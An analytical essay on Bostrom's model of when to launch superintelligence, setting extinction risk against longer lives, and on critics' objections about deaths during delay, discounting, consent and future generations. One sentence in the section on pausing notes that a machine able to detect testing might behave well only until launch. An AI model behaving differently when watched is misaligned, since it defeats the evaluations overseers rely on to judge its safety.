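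Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI is then worth 0.1 of a year's consumption to them, against an expected loss of 0.06 from the risk, so they should continue. As they get richer, they have more to lose. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, the value of a year of life reaches ten times consumption after 40 years. The expected loss then equals the gain, so they should stop, having run a total extinction risk of about one in three.

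If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption compared with today's, people should stop after four or five years, when the total risk has reached about 4%. Even unlimited wealth would make a year only a sixth better for them, so they should never accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction to get it. But if AI also doubled their remaining lifespans, they should accept a risk of up to 57%. People who already live comfortably gain little from more money, so most of the case for taking a large risk comes from the prospect of longer life.

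### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom preferred to compare it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He responded to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and he put the current number of deaths at 170,000 a day.

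He began with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, he took people now alive to have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposed that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of people in that position die each year, and if this rate never rose they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when

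(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97.1%.

This threshold depends on whether the superintelligence cures ageing and on who gets the treatment. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33.3%. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom also posted on LessWrong, imagined that only the world's 3,000 billionaires would benefit. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. But even if the treatment reached only a tenth of the population, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold would still be 77%.

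Another reader objected that a superintelligence might lead to something worse than death, since its owners could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation assumes that people either die or live well, so anyone who takes this danger seriously should accept less risk than he allows.

### When to stop waiting

In practice people could also wait and make the machine safer. Bostrom assumed that each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. With progress of 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and to 40.5% after two. He also assumed that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year until the launch, because that rate gives an average remaining life of 40 years.

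If the risk of dying in the launch is 50%, a person who launches now has a 50% chance of reaching the long life. If she waits a year, she has a 97.5% chance of still being alive and then a 55% chance of surviving the launch, or 53.6% overall, so she should wait. If the risk is 10%, launching now gives her a 90% chance and waiting gives her 97.5% × 91%, or 88.7%, so she should launch now.

The point at which she should stop waiting follows from the same comparison over a very short delay. Let p be the current risk, λ the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. A successful launch gives her 1/m₁ years on average. For each year of delay at these rates, she gains λp/m₁ years from the lower risk and one year from living in the meantime. She loses m₀(1 − p)/m₁ because she may die before the launch. Gains and losses balance when

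λp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁,

which gives

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (λ + m₀).

She should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and progress of 10% a year (λ = 0.105), the level is 18.6%. A risk of 20% takes 8.1 months to fall that far, and a risk of 50% takes 9.4 years. The table gives some of Bostrom's other waiting times.

| Yearly safety progress | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
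|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader found the mistake, and his formula confirms the correction.)

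If safety improves quickly, long waits are unnecessary, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little unless the initial risk is extreme. Launching at a 95% risk makes sense in this model only because safety never improves and people would otherwise die within a few decades.

In this model, people who repeated the calculation each year would eventually find that they should launch, because the risk falls as they wait and each year of waiting shortens the remaining wait by a year. One reader had suspected that they would always find they should wait another few years. Bostrom pointed to a more realistic danger, that each new group of people in charge may have its own reasons to postpone the launch, since they will usually be neither very old nor very ill.

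### How many people die while everyone waits

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% is far too high for a short delay. It would mean 205 million deaths a year in a population of about 8.2 billion. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population.

The discrepancy arises because Bostrom converted an average remaining life of 40 years into a constant death rate. People mostly die when they are old, so relatively few of those now alive will die in the next few years and many more will die in a few decades. This greatly affects the waiting times, which depend on how many people die during the wait, but not the 97.1% threshold, which compares only average lifespans. Bostrom discussed how the old and the young would differ over timing, but the equations in his appendices give everyone the same death rate.

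Bostrom did not run his model with the actual death rate of 0.76% a year. With that rate, and with progress cutting the risk by 10% a year, his formula implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, they should wait about 11 years instead of 8 months.

That somewhat overstates the wait, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The rule still works if m₀ is their death rate at launch, since whether to wait a little longer depends on how many of them are dying then. If that rate had risen to 1%, they should launch at a risk of 8%, after a little under nine years.

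| Yearly death rate at launch | Launch when risk falls to (10% progress) | Wait from 20% risk (10% progress) | Wait from 20% risk (50% progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's assumption) | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 1% | 8.0% | 8.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.76% (present rate) | 6.1% | 11.3 years | 4.4 years |

Someone who cares only about existing people and thinks the risk is 20% and falling slowly therefore has good reason to support a delay of eight to eleven years. The correction matters less if safety improves quickly. It makes no difference to someone who puts the initial risk at 5% and expects safety progress of 10% a year, because she should launch at once on any of these death rates.

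### Discounting, better lives and caution

The calculations so far give a year of life in the thirtieth century as much weight as next year. Bostrom also tried giving each year 3% less weight than the one before. He then supposed that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, and finally that people prefer a safer option to a gamble with the same average result. These are his waiting times with progress of 10% a year. Many are probably too short because they use his death rate of 2.5%.

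| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting greatly reduces the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 years to a person today, while an average of 40 more years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. If the only choice were to launch now or never, she should refuse any risk above 44%. The 97.1% threshold therefore holds only for people who care about their distant future as much as their near future.

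Better lives after the launch are a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. If the life on offer were infinitely good, people should simply maximise their chance of reaching it. With a 3% discount and 10% progress, they should still wait if the risk is above 34%, because each year of waiting would improve their chances on balance. An anti-deathist who puts no limit on the value of a longer life therefore can't conclude from that value alone that the launch should be immediate.

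Bostrom modeled risk aversion with a standard formula in which the value of a life is proportional to its discounted years raised to a power below one, here 0.74. Doubling the years then multiplies the value by only 1.67. He noted that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. But this much caution adds only a year or two of delay in the table. Someone who starts from a risk of 50% would still launch when the chance of killing everyone had fallen to 20.6%.

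### Pausing once the machine exists

Safety may not improve at a steady rate. Bostrom argued that researchers can learn only so much from weaker systems. Once they have the system itself, they can study it directly and use it in safety research, so they should make rapid progress until they have solved the easier problems. In his examples, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years and 25% for the next year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year.

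Suppose such a machine were ready today and safety improved by 5% a year during the five-year stage. With an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause would last 1.3 years and roughly halve the risk, to about 10% or 26%. With an initial risk of 80%, the best pause would last 6.3 years. If safety instead improved by 10% a year, the best pause with an initial risk of 50% would last 4.1 years. Most of these pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumed progress would slow down, so they are only as reliable as his guesses about the timing. He offered no evidence that the early gains would be so large. A machine that could detect that researchers were testing it might also behave well only until the launch.

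Under the same assumption, people have a reason to reach the dangerous stage sooner. Suppose the machine is ten years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. At an initial risk of 20% or 50%, Bostrom found that people would do better to have the machine immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 8.7 years ahead of schedule. He called this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At his assumed death rate, getting the machine ten years sooner saves 22% of people from dying before it arrives. At the present death rate it would save about 7%, or somewhat more as the population ages, so the gain may not justify losing ten years of preparation.

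He also considered the case where nobody knows how dangerous the machine is but researchers can test it repeatedly. People should then decide in advance how they will respond to the results, rather than fix a launch date. In one example, testing lengthens the average pause from a year and a half to three years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a test goes badly.

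Bostrom favoured a pause in which the leading company uses its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thought the leader was only a few months ahead, less than the 1.3 years his examples often call for. A pause that long would probably require rivals, and perhaps the United States and China, to agree.

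Bostrom warned that governments trying to pause AI development could make matters worse. They might exempt military projects, drive the work to less careful countries, or build a powerful surveillance system to enforce a ban. Faster computers might accumulate during a temporary ban and make progress more explosive when it resumed, or the ban might become permanent. One reader replied that most of these are ways for a pause to fail, and that a well-designed agreement could also restrict computers and research. That is reasonable, but someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the kind governments are likely to adopt. Bostrom said that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

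### The old, the young and the full cup

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Under the undiscounted rule with 10% progress, someone with a 5% chance of dying each year should launch when the risk has fallen to 32%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone. For her, m₀ equals m₁, so the launch level is zero, and she should wait as long as the risk is still falling and her death rate has not risen. She may want an earlier launch for her parents' sake, and they may want a later one for hers, but Bostrom guessed that such concerns would roughly cancel out.

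Bostrom thought that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But this depends on who counts as badly off, and if old people count as fortunate because they have already had long lives, the young have the stronger claim. He tested that idea by imagining a single dose of a treatment and two people who could use it, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. Both will die at 30 without it, and either would live to 50 with it. He found it implausible that the 10-year-old has a better claim merely from having lived for fewer years.

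Some people think a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years, so more years add little. Bostrom accepted that superintelligence should come much later if they are right, because the old would have little to gain and the young would risk losing the years that matter. But he argued that extra years seem unattractive now because old people are so often ill and lonely, which would no longer be true after superintelligence. He also cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

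The study shows that many old people value the time they have left, though it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years. But Bostrom is right that the argument for hurrying depends on the anti-deathist claim that death is still a great loss at 90. Someone who rejects that claim can agree with him about everything else and still prefer to delay superintelligence for decades.

### If medicine cures ageing first

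Superintelligence may not be the only way to stop people dying of old age. Bostrom supposed that researchers were about to reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years by other means. People could then wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence, with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring at present rates. If everyone's death rate fell to the level he expects after a launch, the undiscounted rule implies that nobody should launch while safety was still improving. The only remaining reason to hurry would be the hope of a better quality of life.

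A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* criticized Bostrom for considering many rates of safety progress without estimating how likely ordinary medicine was to succeed in the next 20 to 40 years. Bostrom gave no estimate in his replies. He said that progress against ageing had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible.

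Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's argument becomes a good argument for cryonics if one replaces the chance that AI kills everyone with the chance that cryonics fails. A 97% chance of failure would be acceptable, and failure would harm only people who were already dead. Bostrom agreed that better cryonics would be a reason to wait longer. He thought present methods might be good enough, but very few people use them. He added that waiting has other dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and that if people could protect themselves from these and from ageing, they should develop AI much more slowly.

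Anti-deathists who fear superintelligence therefore have a particular reason to support research on ageing. A successful treatment would save lives directly, and it would also mean that far fewer people died during any delay taken to make AI safer.

### People who do not exist yet

LessWrong's Oliver Habryka objected to the premise of counting only people now alive, which he considered about as reasonable as advising someone who will kill anyone in order to survive. He also argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and probably to drive humanity extinct long ago.

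Bostrom's simple threshold implies that if people in the past had found a process with a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 97% chance of killing everyone, they should have used it. If they had 40 years left on average, it would have raised their remaining life expectancy to 42 years. A defender could say that if they had failed, nobody alive now would have lost anything, because none of us would ever have existed. People who are glad that their ancestors did not take such risks will not find this convincing.

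Bostrom replied that he didn't think the person-affecting view was the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more complicated morality, and that philosophers normally work out what each part implies. He also argued that the person-affecting view describes politics better than the impersonal view does, since governments spend much more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and leave large debts to their successors. Habryka answered that caring less about the future is very different from not caring whether there is one. He expected almost any politician to agree that universal infertility would be a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

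Another participant doubted that the public cares so strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and the experiments by Schubert and his colleagues. But most people in those experiments did judge extinction uniquely bad when told that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future. Habryka is probably right that few people are indifferent to extinction, even though most people rarely think about it.

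People would not need to care much about future generations for the answer to change. One reader used Bostrom's model to calculate how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial extinction risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from 18.6% to 6.3%.

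The same reader drew a comparison from a footnote in which Bostrom wrote that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would condemn the second plan, even though it guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

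Bostrom answered that he meant the threshold to show only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, although he had titled his table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone starts with the same chance. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they rely on more than adding up years of life. Someone who appeals to them should also ask whether it is wrong to launch a machine that will probably kill billions of people who never agreed to it.

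### Who agreed to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom wrote nothing about consent. He accepted that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, which he thought might go too far, but he wanted the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence. Häggström had long admired Bostrom and was shocked by Bostrom's paper, which he feared would encourage Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to move even faster.

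Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had raised a similar objection on LessWrong. He thought Bostrom had let a utilitarian planner decide about the surgery without asking what the patient wanted. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that one can work out what different choices would do for people without settling who ought to decide. He also expected the real decision to come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thought it useful for people to know which choices to push for.

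This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand for a vote. Surgery affects one patient, who can refuse it, whereas nobody can refuse a superintelligence that other people launch. A ban has a similar problem, since it would also apply to dying people who would gladly take the risk. A majority vote would still impose the decision on whichever group lost, but it would at least stop a few companies from deciding for everyone.

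Kulveit and Häggström also thought Bostrom had left out most of what people want. Kulveit mentioned people's wishes for their children to live happy lives, for the world not to end, and for a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that people also want happy lives for their parents, which favours building superintelligence sooner. He added that most people already don't understand the technology in their world, and that AI could help explain that world to them. He admitted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis of extinction, which he had put off.

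Häggström guessed that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He had no survey to support this, but it fits Pew's finding that most Americans would not want treatments to slow ageing. Bostrom could reply that these people have misjudged how good a long and healthy life would be. Häggström called that paternalism, and he did not think anyone should impose a high risk of death on people to give them longer lives.

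### Opposing both death and superintelligence

Yudkowsky once cited 150,000 deaths a day as a reason to build superintelligence sooner. By 2025 he and Soares wanted governments to ban advanced AI, the computers needed to build it, and research into better algorithms. Their support for a ban is consistent with opposing death, because they think a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone and so save nobody from old age.

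Bostrom's model supports advocates of delay if they are right about the danger. At a 99% risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching immediately gives people an average of 14 more years of life, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. The deaths during a delay are still terrible, but hurrying would not prevent them. If the risk started at 99% and fell by 10% a year, people should wait 15.9 years even at the high death rate Bostrom assumes, or 35.5 years if it fell by only 1% a year.

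Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually. They suggest that people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence might be able to do it safely. Producing such people would take decades, and a large share of those now alive would die in the meantime. An anti-deathist can accept this delay only if she expects faster methods to remain very dangerous or also cares about the people who will come later.

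Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, drew the opposite conclusion from the same concern for people now alive. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress, and that the LessWrong community avoided admitting this. He added that the people who would die include members' own parents. He also rejected the longtermist reply that more than 10²³ possible people count as much as those now alive. On that view, he argued, everyone living today would count for almost nothing, and he would not take seriously any morality with that result.

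One reader objected that a delayed cure is a lost benefit rather than a harm, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have made a discovery. Barnett answered that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. The reader agreed that stopping the surgeon would harm the patient, but said people have no right to the results of research that nobody has done yet.

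Barnett's comparison is persuasive if the surgeon can probably save the patient, but it fails if the operation is likely to kill the patient and everyone else in the hospital. Governments already forbid doctors to sell untested drugs, and some people die waiting for drugs that turn out to work, but few would call every such rule a killing. Barnett acknowledged that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. If he is right that it is low, a long pause would lead to many millions of deaths for little gain in safety. At a risk of 20% or more, his own concern for people now alive is a reason to wait, provided the delay makes the machine safer.
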